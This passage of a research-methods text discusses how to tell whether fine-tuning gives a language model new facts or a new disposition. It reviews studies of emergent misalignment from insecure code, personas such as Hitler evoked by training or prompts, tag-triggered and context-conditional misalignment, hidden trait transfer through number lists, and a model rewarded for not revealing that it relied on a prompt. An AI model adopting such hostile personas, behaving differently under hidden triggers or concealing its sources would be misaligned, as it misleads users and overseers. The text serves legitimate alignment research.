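Questions a model cannot answer measure its tendency to guess more directly. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which usually admitted ignorance when they lacked an answer. Each was trained on each of three datasets, two of invented facts and one of news from the first half of 2025. In all six cases, ordinary fine-tuning taught the facts perfectly, but the model no longer admitted ignorance on any of the unanswerable questions. One question was about a death that Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, that of Pope Francis. Before fine-tuning, Llama replied that it knew of no such announcement. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it replied, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

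Admitting ignorance is a disposition by the definition used here, and the training data for these models included no character who bluffs. Training data can therefore change a trait without demonstrating one, so a study of character has to measure abstention before and after training, even if abstention is not its subject.

It is less clear that the newness of the facts caused the change. Training on questions that all have confident answers rewards answering, whether or not the facts are new. In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the Unknown questions, which made up half of the set, with "I don't know". The tuned model then answered 58.7% of test questions at the best stopping point and 55.6% after 50 epochs. At both points, 61.8% of its answers were correct. The model tuned on the original answers responded to every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0%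 to 38.8%. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier work with a similar finding, that tuned models respond to questions they can't answer by imitating the replies that training attached to unfamiliar questions. Control runs on neutral facts in the same format can separate the effect of the format from that of the content.

The loss is also avoidable. Shen and colleagues froze most of the model's weights and penalised changes to its original output on copies of the training text with the names changed. Models trained this way learned the facts almost perfectly and still abstained on at least 95% of the unanswerable questions, as judged by people. A model can therefore learn new facts without starting to guess, and two models with the same new knowledge can differ in how readily they guess because of the training method. However, both models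 tested were chat models that their developers had already trained to abstain. The results show how fragile that training is, and they may not apply to a base model, which hasn't had it.

Out-of-context reasoning from the new facts can also lead a model to false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trace both correct and false inferences to a single mechanism, which links concepts that occur together whether or not one causes the other. If a model learns that several people who live in Paris speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris, it infers that Raul speaks French. If it learns that the same people code in Java, it infers that Raul does too.

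The researchers tested this on five open models, using invented people divided into five groups. Each group shared two attributes, such as a city and a language. The training data gave both attributes for a fifth of the people and only the first for the rest, and the researchers then tested the models on the missing attribute. The score was the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top. Real pairs of city and language scored between 0.00 and 0.13. Arbitrary pairs, such as sports with music, mostly scored below 2, the score expected from random guessing among the five answers of the right type. However, Qwen-2-7B scored 4.55 when the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages. Four people per group with both attributes could be enough to establish a link.

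Huang and colleagues explain the speed of this learning with a one-layer version of the network. Among the weights that fit the training data, gradient descent (the usual training procedure) tends to find those with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns account for many separate entries. A pattern that covers a whole group gives a lower nuclear norm than a list of individuals, and the reduction is the same whether the pattern reflects a coincidence or a real connection.

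The drug-recall team's inventory should therefore include traits that regularly accompany a fact. If the few pharmacists in the documents who report contamination also distrust regulators, the model may attribute that distrust to any pharmacist who reports a fault.

### Checking that the tuned model can retrieve the fact

After training, the team must confirm that the model learned the recall and can retrieve it in the form that the test will use. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show how large the gap can be between learning a fact and retrieving it. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one copy on invented capitals written only as statements, and the other on the same capitals in five forms, including questions and dialogue. In the second stage, they trained both copies on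 the same statements about new capitals. The table gives the percentage of new capitals that each copy then produced.

| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
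| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |

Only the first of these requests appeared in either stage. The first copy had learned the capitals just as well as the second, but its score fell almost to zero when a colon replaced "is". Training it four times as long did not help with the list form, "- Capital of X:". Success depended mainly on how closely the last words of the request matched the training sentence, and adding an irrelevant passage before the request made no difference.

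Such gaps will probably be smaller in larger models and in finished assistants, which have seen many kinds of request. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 60% on the list form. But the gaps could still mislead a study of character. If the recall documents are news items and the test consists of messages from patients, a model that never mentions the recall may look indifferent to patients when it has only failed to retrieve the fact. The direct question about the recall should therefore come in a patient's message.

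If the model fails that check, the team can teach it the form with unrelated material. When Jang and colleagues used currencies in the first stage, the average over the two colon forms at the bottom of the table rose from 1% to 94%. Even capitals paired with the wrong countries raised it to 68%. This training adds no information about the recall, but every model in the comparison should receive it.

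Training loss, the error that training reduces, can't replace questioning the model about the facts. Davidson and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly while the gap between recognising and producing a fact opened and closed. When they changed the answers to facts that models had already learned, the models produced only the new answers but accepted both the old and the new as correct. A model trained on the recall of a real drug might likewise report the recall when asked what happened, but still agree that the drug is on sale as normal. The check should therefore test for the old belief as well as the new one.

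### How a wrong inventory misleads

Suppose the documents mention that the drug can cause fainting. The base model already knew this but mentioned it in only 10% of its replies to patients, while the tuned model mentions it in 50%. If the team wrongly marks the fact as new, they will include it in the base model's prompt for the comparison. The prompt draws attention to fainting, so the base model now mentions it in, say, 45% of replies. Because the remaining gap is only 5 points, the team concludes that the model simply learned about a side effect, when training actually made it more likely to mention one it already knew about.

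The opposite mistake, grading a fact as known when the base model doesn't know it, is easy to make when the fact has few possible answers. A base model that knows nothing about the recall will sometimes guess March because there are only twelve months, and 160 samples will almost certainly include a correct answer. The team then grades the month as WeaklyKnown and leaves it out of k′, so the untuned model has no date in its prompt. The tuned model asks patients when they bought their tablets because it knows which month matters, while the untuned model doesn't ask. Fine-tuning then appears to have made the model more conscientious, when it only taught the model the date.

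Comparing the base model's success rate with chance would reveal lucky guesses about the month. The team can report its comparison of the models with and without the facts that remain in the middle grades, as it would for contentious beliefs. If the tuned model stands out in only one version, the claim about its character depends on whether the base model knew those facts.

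## Giving the untuned model the same facts in its prompt

Once the drug-recall team has listed the facts that training added, it can put them in the untuned model's prompt. The untuned model with this prompt is the informed comparator, the baseline for judging the fine-tuned model. If the two behave alike, new information is enough to explain the change in behaviour. If they differ, the cause may be a new disposition or a flaw in the comparison.

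The team settles on the facts and the test questions before writing the prompts. It asks both models about each fact directly, to confirm that both can state it. It then asks both models each test question many times, in separate conversations. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which reply scores them.

### Facts, examples and descriptions

The prompt can contain the new facts alone, the training examples themselves, or a direct description of the suspected persona.

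| Prompt | In the drug case | What a match with the tuned model shows |
|---|---|---|
| New facts alone | A plain statement of the batch, the month and the contaminant | The untuned model's usual character would behave this way if it knew the facts |
| Training examples | Several hundred of the news items, notices and dialogues | The untuned model can pick up the behaviour from the same material without any change to its weights |
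| Description of the persona | An instruction to play a pharmacist who always volunteers warnings | The untuned model can already play such a character |

Only the first prompt, which gives the facts alone, isolates the effect of information. The training examples also contain a tone, implied speakers and perhaps demonstrations of a trait, so if prompting with them reproduces the tuned model's behaviour, the result doesn't show whether the facts or one of these other features caused it. A description of the persona leaves out the facts that the tuned model can recall, so the team should also test the description and the facts together. The combined prompt approximates p0(y|z, k′, x), the informed persona in the null hypothesis.

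Suppose that the tuned model mentions the recall in 68% of its replies to patients who ask only about taking the tablet with food. The untuned model never mentions it without additions to its prompt, but does so in 40% of replies when given the facts, 66% when given the training examples, and 70% when given both the facts and the description. The facts then account for 40 of the 68 percentage points. The other two prompts show that the untuned model can also produce the remaining 28, so on this measure fine-tuning has changed which character the model plays by default without adding a new one.

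Putting a fact in the prompt also makes it more salient, which can inflate the 40%. The team can reduce this effect by placing the recall among twenty other facts about medicines, and measure it with a prompt of the same length about something else. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used two such controls in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, where they evoked historical characters with biographical facts. One control contained neutral facts of the same length, and the other contained facts shuffled from other characters.

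### Which model counts as untuned

The "untuned" model is the base model in some studies, but in many others it is a chat model that its developers had already fine-tuned to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The labels can be misleading, as when Milano and Marocco (2026) use "base" for an instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5 in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*.

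A chat model may refuse to play a hostile character, or break character to say that it is only an AI, whereas the base model would just continue the character's speech. The chat model's failure then reflects its earlier safety training, so it is weak evidence about which personas the model learned in pretraining.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with its starting model shows what the latest round of fine-tuning changed, but testing a claim about the base model's personas also requires running the base model. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team would give this one a document to continue. The document could be an interview that opens with a notice of the recall and a description of the pharmacist, and stops just before the pharmacist's next answer.

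Chat models also differ in their training history, and Zhao and colleagues found that this history can change how widely the effects of later fine-tuning spread. A study should therefore name the exact version it started from and any further training that version had received. The experiments below mostly used chat models, so they are only indirect evidence about the base repertoire.

### How much prompt search to report

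A failed comparison means little if the researchers tried only one prompt. For prompts, the budget that defines accessible support includes the number tried, who or what wrote them, their maximum length, and the number of replies sampled from each. The effort spent on prompts should bear some relation to the effort spent on training. If a team prepared thousands of documents and tested several learning rates, one handwritten sentence is not a fair comparison.

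Trying more prompts can also make the best one look better than it is. Suppose that fifty prompts each produce a behaviour in exactly half of replies, and the team measures each on 100 independent replies. The standard error is 5 percentage points, and the best of the fifty measurements will be about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, at around 61%. The team would seem to have found a better prompt, even though all fifty are equally good. It should therefore choose the prompt on one set of questions, measure it on another, and report results for the typical prompt as well as the best.

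The prompt's description of the pharmacist may name traits and the new facts, but it should not mention the test situations. If it lists the tuned model's answers to the test questions, the untuned model can copy them, and their matching answers are not evidence about character.

### Weird generalisation, with and without training

The best-known cases for this method are the experiments on weird generalisation, in which narrow and often harmless training data broadly change a model's persona. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) ran the bird-name experiment that produced a nineteenth-century persona. They also fine-tuned a model on 90 questions and answers containing details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each answer was harmless and would fit many people, but the tuned model took on Hitler's identity and gave harmful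 answers about other subjects.

These cases look like evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's character in strange ways. In a blog post of February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether the same material would have the same effect without any training. They placed between 0 and 32 of the biographical answers in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They then asked it five questions about its identity, such as its name and birthplace, and five that tested alignment, meaning how well its answers fit a harmless assistant. The alignment questions included what it would do as ruler of the world, what it thought about gender roles, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. They asked each question in 20 separate conversations for each number of facts, and a second language model scored the replies.

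The model identified as Hitler in half of its replies when the prompt contained about six facts, and in nearly all of them by fifteen. Its alignment scores also fell as facts were added, by an amount that depended on the questions.

| Questions put to Llama 3.3 70B | Alignment without the facts | Alignment with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Five main questions | about 92 | about 53 |
| Broader set of 38 questions | about 91 | about 74 |
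| Emergent-misalignment questions within the broader set | about 91 | about 68 |

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training leads to harmful behaviour more broadly, as in the insecure-code experiments. The broader question set also covers daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society, and many of those questions give the model little opportunity to express a Hitler persona. Berczi and colleagues also report a score of 20 to 30 for Llama with 32 facts but don't explain how it relates to the 53, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

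Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that published rates of emergent misalignment depend on the small set of questions used, the model that judges the replies and the thresholds. They compared eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles. An untuned model given the facts in its prompt may therefore match the tuned model's overall score and still behave differently, so the team should compare each behaviour separately.

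The result also replicated with other models and characters, but the strength of the effect varied. GPT-4.1 reached about 90% on identity, but its alignment fell only to between 70 and 80. It was much more susceptible to the Terminator, who is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the sequel. When the prompt set the conversation in 1984, a single example made about 44% of GPT-4.1's replies evil, while Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples. With prompts about US presidents, 40% to 60% of replies were typical of the president in question. How easily a prompt can evoke a persona evidently depends on the model as well as on how famous the character is.

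Three of the original datasets, on archaic bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes, produced essentially no change of persona when their examples were put in the prompt, even with 90 examples. If the team compared the tuned model only against a prompt containing the training examples, it would wrongly conclude that the nineteenth-century persona was new. A model of how the effects of examples in a prompt add up helps explain why.

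### Belief dynamics in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a prompt as evidence about which concept, such as a persona, applies. They write c for the target concept and c′ for everything else. The odds of c are its probability divided by that of c′, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Even chances give log-odds of 0, a probability of 1% gives −4.6, and a probability of 99% gives 4.6. Their formula is

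log o(c|x) = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ is the strength of the evidence. Because α lies between 0 and 1, the exponent makes each further example count for less than the one before. The last term describes steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activity. The steering strength is m, and a converts it into log-odds.

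Because these terms add in log-odds, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The first few examples hardly change the answers, then the behaviour shifts quickly around the point where the log-odds cross zero, and finally it levels off. Without steering, the crossing comes at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using five personas, such as a psychopath and a moral nihilist, with 1,000 statements for each. The prompt contained up to 128 examples of a persona saying whether it would make a statement, and the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer as the persona would about a new statement. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The researchers fitted the parameters to averages over many questions and considered only a choice between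 one concept and its complement. The formula therefore describes average shifts in behaviour well in these tests, but the tests don't show how a model chooses among many personas.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what this implies for the bird names. Suppose that a persona starts at a probability of 1% and that α is 0.5, so that evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. If the model reaches 50% at six examples, as Llama did with the Hitler facts, γ must be 4.6/√6, or about 1.9. Fifteen examples then give a probability of about 93%. Now suppose that the persona is equally present in the model, again starting at 1%, but each bird name is ten times weaker as evidence. The model then needs 600 examples to reach 50%, a hundred times as many, and 90 examples give a probability of only about 6%.

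Bird names may be weak evidence of who is speaking because a list of old ones could come from a nineteenth-century naturalist or from a modern assistant whose user wants old names. The second explanation fits the prompt just as well and requires no change of character. By contrast, a speaker who was born in Austria near the German border and loves Wagner is a particular sort of person, and each further detail narrows the choice. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the method needs a coherent character that is broadly represented in pretraining, and that lists of cities, dishes and birds correspond less closely to one.

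That suggestion concerns how well the examples point to a persona. To find out whether the untuned model can already adopt the persona, the team should describe it directly, for instance by asking the model to answer as a naturalist of the 1880s. Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B similar system prompts for ten historical figures and five typical members of past eras, describing each one's identity, period and limits of knowledge. A judge found that the model adopted the identity in 100% of its replies to questions about its name, birthplace, era and occupation. If a naturalist prompt reproduced the bird-name model's answers, the persona would predate the fine-tuning, and the team would need to explain how training on bird names had selected it.

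### Arguing a trained model out of its persona

The reverse comparison gives the fine-tuned model a prompt meant to restore the original assistant. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts for five epochs and filled its prompt with counter-evidence, which consisted of ordinary assistant answers such as that an AI has no body and so wears no glasses. After the second epoch, when the model identified as Hitler in 71% of replies, the counter-evidence recovered 68% of the alignment that training had removed. After the fifth, when the model identified as Hitler in 99% of replies, it recovered 14%.

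One could read the second figure as a sign that the later model had acquired a deeper kind of character. The log-odds offer a simpler reading. Berczi and colleagues propose that training and prompting both add to the same total:

log-odds of the persona = prior + Δ_training + Δ_prompt

An identity rate of 71% corresponds to log-odds of 0.9, and 99% corresponds to 4.6. If the counter-evidence subtracts 2.5 in both cases, the earlier model's rate falls from 71% to 17%, while the later model's falls only from 99% to 89%. The same persona with a greater weight would produce this pattern, so resistance to a prompt is weak evidence that training created something new. The equation is a proposal, since Berczi and colleagues have not yet fitted training and prompting together.

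They also found that four or eight pieces of counter-evidence at first made the models from the first two epochs more likely to identify as Hitler. They think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and triggered the persona before the content could counteract it. In related experiments, they produced personas that appeared only when a question carried a certain tag. The drug-recall team should therefore test how its prompt format affects the model with neutral content before comparing the effects of different facts.

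### Role-play as a confound

A prompted model may produce the right answers because it has inferred that the user wants it to play a role. One reader of the blog post put fifteen of the biographical answers into a single message to Llama 3.3 70B and asked a further question. One reply included the comment that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of somebody, and another described the views that such a person would probably hold. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and conceded that inducing a persona by prompt is largely role-play. They also reported that fine-tuned personas went further in early experiments, and that prompted models' replies ranged from open imitation to speech with no sign of acting.

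The prompted model may only be playing a role, which makes it a weaker comparator if the tuned model isn't. A model prompted to act as a pharmacist who volunteers warnings might do so only because the prompt asked, and stop when the conversation moves on. But fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a deeper change. Sturgeon and colleagues compared several ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a persona, using beliefs from a past era that are now known to be false, such as that an ether carries light waves. They made the model assert such a belief in character, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed.

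After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model defended the claim 14% of the time and reasoned from it consistently afterward 35% of the time. A more elaborate method, Open Character Training, raised these rates to 62% and 70%. This method first trains the model to prefer replies that follow a written description of the character, then fine-tunes it on the character's reflections about itself. A model with emergent misalignment defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time, though on a different set of claims.

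The ordinary fine-tuned persona was shallow too, even though the test gave it some help by keeping the persona's system prompt in place. Depth therefore seems to depend on the kind of training, not only on whether a persona was trained or prompted. The drug-recall team can't dismiss a matching prompt as "only role-play" until it has shown that the tuned model holds its position for longer under the same challenge.

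Sturgeon and colleagues also show that the choice of measure can hide a difference between prompting and fine-tuning. The model adopted the identity 100% of the time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning. On open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a judge rated how fully the model stayed in character from 0 to 100. The prompted model averaged 59 and the fine-tuned model 87. A prompted model that gives the right name may therefore still fall well short of the tuned model in outlook.

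### A weak comparator in a study of paranoia

Milano and Marocco's study shows how much depends on the prompt. They fine-tuned two chat models on 1,000 everyday situations, each with two healthy and two paranoid reactions, to answer with the number of a paranoid one. They did the same for depression and trained healthy versions for comparison. In later tests, the paranoid version of Llama gave 89% of its probability to threatening interpretations of ambiguous events, against 18% for the healthy version. The effect also spread to open-ended writing, even though the training answers were only digits.

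Milano and Marocco then tested whether training had done more than role-play could by comparing the tuned models with Qwen-2.5 prompted to "act paranoid". The prompted model produced what they describe as a superficial simulation, interrupted by refusals, notes that an AI doesn't experience paranoia, and advice to seek professional help. The tuned models produced persecutory stories with no such notes. Milano and Marocco conclude that paranoia was the tuned models' default response pattern rather than a performance.

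The comparison shows only that one short instruction to a safety-trained model did not reproduce the effect. Milano and Marocco report no rates for the prompted model and no search over prompts. The instruction names a trait without giving the model a character, a history or any of the situations used in training. The disclaimers also come from the assistant persona that the developers added, so we can't infer from them whether the base model contains a paranoid speaker who never apologises.

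Milano and Marocco could have made a stronger comparison. For the tuned models, they measured the probability of each permitted answer to a questionnaire, which leaves no room for refusals or disclaimers, and they could have done the same for the prompted model. They could also have put some of the training situations and their paranoid answers in the prompt, or described a paranoid character in detail and asked the model to write that character's diary. If the best of these prompts still fell far short of 89% on new questions, the result would be much harder to explain by role-play. The base versions of both models would provide another comparison.

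### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Even with good prompts, a model can draw different conclusions from a fact in its context than from the same fact in its weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or placing all or a large part of the set in its prompt. The test questions required simple inferences. One dataset described fictional celebrities, some only with the name before the description and others in both orders. The model then had to pick the names of the first group from their descriptions alone. It was nearly always right with the facts in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it tended to pick names that had appeared as answers in training.

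The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. In a larger set about an invented animal kingdom, where many facts supported each other, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed statements, though the prompt still did better. When training had given only the larger category that a category belonged to, and no other facts about it, the prompt helped little. An average over all inferences would therefore poorly predict the result on any single test question.

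In the drug-recall team's comparison, the untuned model may draw inferences from the recall documents that the tuned model misses. Suppose the documents name the factory that made the contaminated batch, and a patient asks about another product from that factory. With the documents in its prompt, the untuned model connects the two facts and warns the patient. The tuned model has learned both facts but doesn't connect them, so it gives no warning and appears indifferent. The team should test whether each model can make the inference when asked directly, and compare their dispositions only on questions where both can.

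Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having a model reason over the facts in its prompt and adding the resulting rephrasings, reversals and further inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often matched or beat the prompted one. The team could do the same before training if it also adds the new inferences to k′. Generated text can introduce opinions as well as inferences, so the team would need to inventory it in the same way as the original documents.

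The tuned model may also treat a fact as its own knowledge, while the untuned model treats it as something the user supplied. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to remove this difference. They marked a false fact in the system prompt with a tag and measured what they call the belief rate, the share of replies that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of 0.09, partly because it cited the prompt. In a separate test on 80 facts, 30% of its replies acted on the fact, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt.

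They then fine-tuned the model on documents about many facts, with each document's fact in the tag at the top. The belief rate for facts outside the training set was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On some multi-step reasoning questions, the model came close to one trained by synthetic document fine-tuning on the single fact being tested. But it abandoned the fact more often when a user insisted that it was wrong. It also did worse on events dated after its pretraining data ended, which would include a recent drug recall, because it tended to attribute these events to the prompt.

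This comparator has now been fine-tuned too, and the training could have changed its dispositions along with its treatment of facts. If so, a match with the drug-recall model would be hard to interpret. As precautions, Sutradhar and Roger mixed in ordinary requests with the original model's own answers, and chose a learning rate at which the model didn't believe the false facts when the tag was absent. Scores on three standard ability tests stayed within the noise. None of this measures character, so the team would have to put its own test questions to the trained comparator with an empty tag and check that the answers match those of the original model.

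A further stage of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate again, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag. A comparator is worse if its role-play is hidden, because when the model gives disclaimers, the team can count them and report replies with and without them.

### Equal answers that respond differently to new evidence

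Two models can also give the same answer but revise it differently, because the same estimate can rest on different amounts of evidence. For example, someone who starts out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

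Language models show such differences even when the evidence is the same. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the counts. They chose cases in which the two led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In five of the six models they ran locally, the estimates moved apart. In four of these, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate from the full record, while in the fifth, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far. The difference largely disappeared when models first reasoned in writing and wrote down the counts.

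Li and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned beliefs, but the formula from Bigelow and colleagues gives a reason to expect a similar effect. The earlier persona reaches even chances after six examples in the prompt, while training could bring a model to even chances with an empty prompt. Six more examples would then raise the prompted model to about 87% and the trained model to about 99%, because later examples count for less and the prompted model already has six. This assumes that training changes only the starting point b.

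The drug-recall team might therefore find that its two models give the same advice until a regulator's statement that the recall was a mistake appears in the conversation. If the tuned model then keeps warning patients and the comparator stops, the tuned model may have become stubborn or distrustful of authority, or facts learned in training may simply be harder to override than facts in a prompt. To check, the team can include a neutral fact in the same training, such as a new colour for the drug's packaging, and contradict that too. If the tuned model is just as slow to give up the colour, its persistence probably comes from having learned both facts in training. If it gives up the colour readily but holds on to the recall, learning in training can't explain the difference, because it learned both facts that way.

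## Training runs that share facts but differ in disposition

The informed comparator gets its facts from a prompt, while the tuned model learns them in training, so a difference in their behaviour may only reflect where the facts came from. The drug-recall team can avoid this problem by training every model in the comparison. It can then vary the new facts and the demonstrations of the trait separately to see which changes the model's behaviour.

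### The four runs

Suppose the trait is a habit of volunteering warnings. The team trains four copies of the same starting model, each on 2,000 documents and 2,000 dialogues.

| Run | Subject of the documents | What the assistant adds to its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Old recalls that the model already knows | A remark on how the medicine works |
| New facts only | The new recall | A remark on how the medicine works |
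| Demonstrations only | Old recalls that the model already knows | A warning that the model already knows |
| Both | The new recall | A warning that the model already knows |

No dialogue mentions the new recall. If the "both" run included warnings about it, that run would contain material missing from the other three, and the team couldn't separate the effect of those warnings.

The runs should match in the length and format of the texts, the number of weight updates and the general topic. Otherwise, a stronger trait after the "both" run might only reflect longer training. Models can still learn different amounts from equal training, so the team should also check that both models trained on the new recall can answer questions about it.

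The same model should write the texts for all four runs, under the same neutral instructions, because text can carry a trait that no reader would notice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time, and 25% of the time after fine-tuning on the lists.

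The "neither" model is worth training even though the untuned model is already available. An experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows why the untuned model is a poor substitute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on stories in which characters argue that morality should prioritize either future generations or people alive today. Some characters had ties to prestigious universities and others to less prestigious ones. The tuned models then chose between fictional charities.

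| Training stories | Choices of the future-focused charity |
|---|---|
| None | 16.3% |
| Positions assigned to universities at random | 69.2% |
| Prestigious characters argue for the future | 71.8% |
| Prestigious characters argue for the present | 44.8% |

The stories in the last row moved the choices 28.5 points towards the future relative to the untuned model, but 24.4 points towards the present relative to the model trained on random assignments.

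### A worked example

The following rates are invented. The team asks each model 500 neutral questions, which don't mention the recall, and counts the replies that include an unprompted warning.

| | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5% | 9% |
| Demonstrations | 30% | 52% |

The facts alone add 4 points and the demonstrations alone add 25. If the two effects simply added up, the model trained on both would volunteer warnings in 5 + 4 + 25 = 34% of replies. The observed rate is 18 points higher, and this excess is the interaction:

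52 − 30 − 9 + 5 = 18

A rate p measured on n independent replies has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The interaction combines four such rates, so its standard error is

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.52 × 0.48)/500] ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 points. The interaction is more than five standard errors from zero, which looks conclusive.

However, this standard error covers only the randomness in sampling replies from four particular models. Training also has random elements, such as the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the seed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 ten times on the same data, which included the biographical answers that evoke Hitler (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Under one test prompt, some of the models never identified as Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of replies.

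If the rates in the drug study vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the interaction with one model per run is √(4 × 8² + 3.4²), or about 16.4 points. An estimate of 18 points would then be only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. Collecting more replies would hardly help, because the standard error would stay above 16 points. Using five seeds per run, or twenty models in all, would reduce it to 7.3 points, and using ten would reduce it to 5.2.

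### What an interaction can mean

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. In the example, the facts alone multiply the odds of a warning by about 1.9 and the demonstrations alone by about 8.1. Multiplying the starting odds of 5 to 95 by both factors gives a predicted rate of about 45%. The observed 52% is still higher, but the difference in log odds is only about one standard error, even before accounting for variation between seeds.

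Most of the apparent interaction could therefore come from two ordinary changes in the weight of an existing persona. If that persona gives all the warnings, and each kind of training multiplies its odds by a constant, the effects on the warning rate won't be additive even though training has created no new persona. The team should decide which scale to measure the interaction on before it sees the results.

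An interaction that survives on both scales still has at least two possible explanations. One is that the disposition appears only where the new facts apply. For example, the recall may be relevant to a question about taking a blood-pressure tablet with food, even if the question doesn't mention it, and a model that tends to warn people then has one more thing to warn them about. The team can test this explanation by sorting its questions by subject. If it is right, the extra warnings should be common in answers about the recalled drug, rarer in answers about other medicines and absent from answers about ladders.

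Alternatively, the facts may have given the model a reason for the disposition. If the recall documents describe patients who fell ill because nobody told them about the contaminant, the model has a reason to warn people about anything. The extra warnings should extend to ladders, and they should become less common if the team repeats the fact runs with an equally new but harmless fact, such as a change in packaging colour. If the harmless fact produces the same interaction, the reason in the recall documents can't be the cause.

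### The same code for different reasons

Published experiments rarely include all four runs, but several keep the content of the training data nearly fixed and change what it implies about the speaker. The best-known example is the first study of emergent misalignment (Betley et al., 2025), which used three datasets. In the insecure dataset, users ask for help with a program and the assistant gives them code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. In the secure dataset, the assistant answers the same requests with safe code. In the educational dataset, the assistant gives the same flawed code as in the insecure one, but users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

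Only the insecure dataset made models broadly misaligned, so knowing how to write flawed code can't explain the hostility. Betley and colleagues attributed the difference to whether the request gave an innocent reason for wanting such code, which is close to the persona account's explanation.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that the educational models were more affected than they had seemed. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with seven seeds and asked each model the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, 100 times each. The educational models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers wrapped the questions in text about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions, so the wrapper alone did not cause the increase. In GPT-4o, the educational models reached only 0.3% with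 the same wrapper, so the effect depends on the model.

The original explanation is still plausible, since a request for teaching material suppressed the general effect. But it must also allow for a trait that remains tied to a context. In terms of the persona mixture, training seems to have raised the weight of a hostile persona mainly for prompts that resemble the training data, so a single set of weights for all questions would not describe the change.

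The four-run design relies on neutral filler, which can hide a trait in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. The table shows the results when a system prompt told the models to format their answers as text inside a Python program.

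| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The drug-recall team should therefore ask its neutral questions both plainly and in the format of the training texts. It should test all four models in both formats, because the format alone could change the rate of warnings.

### Inoculation prompting

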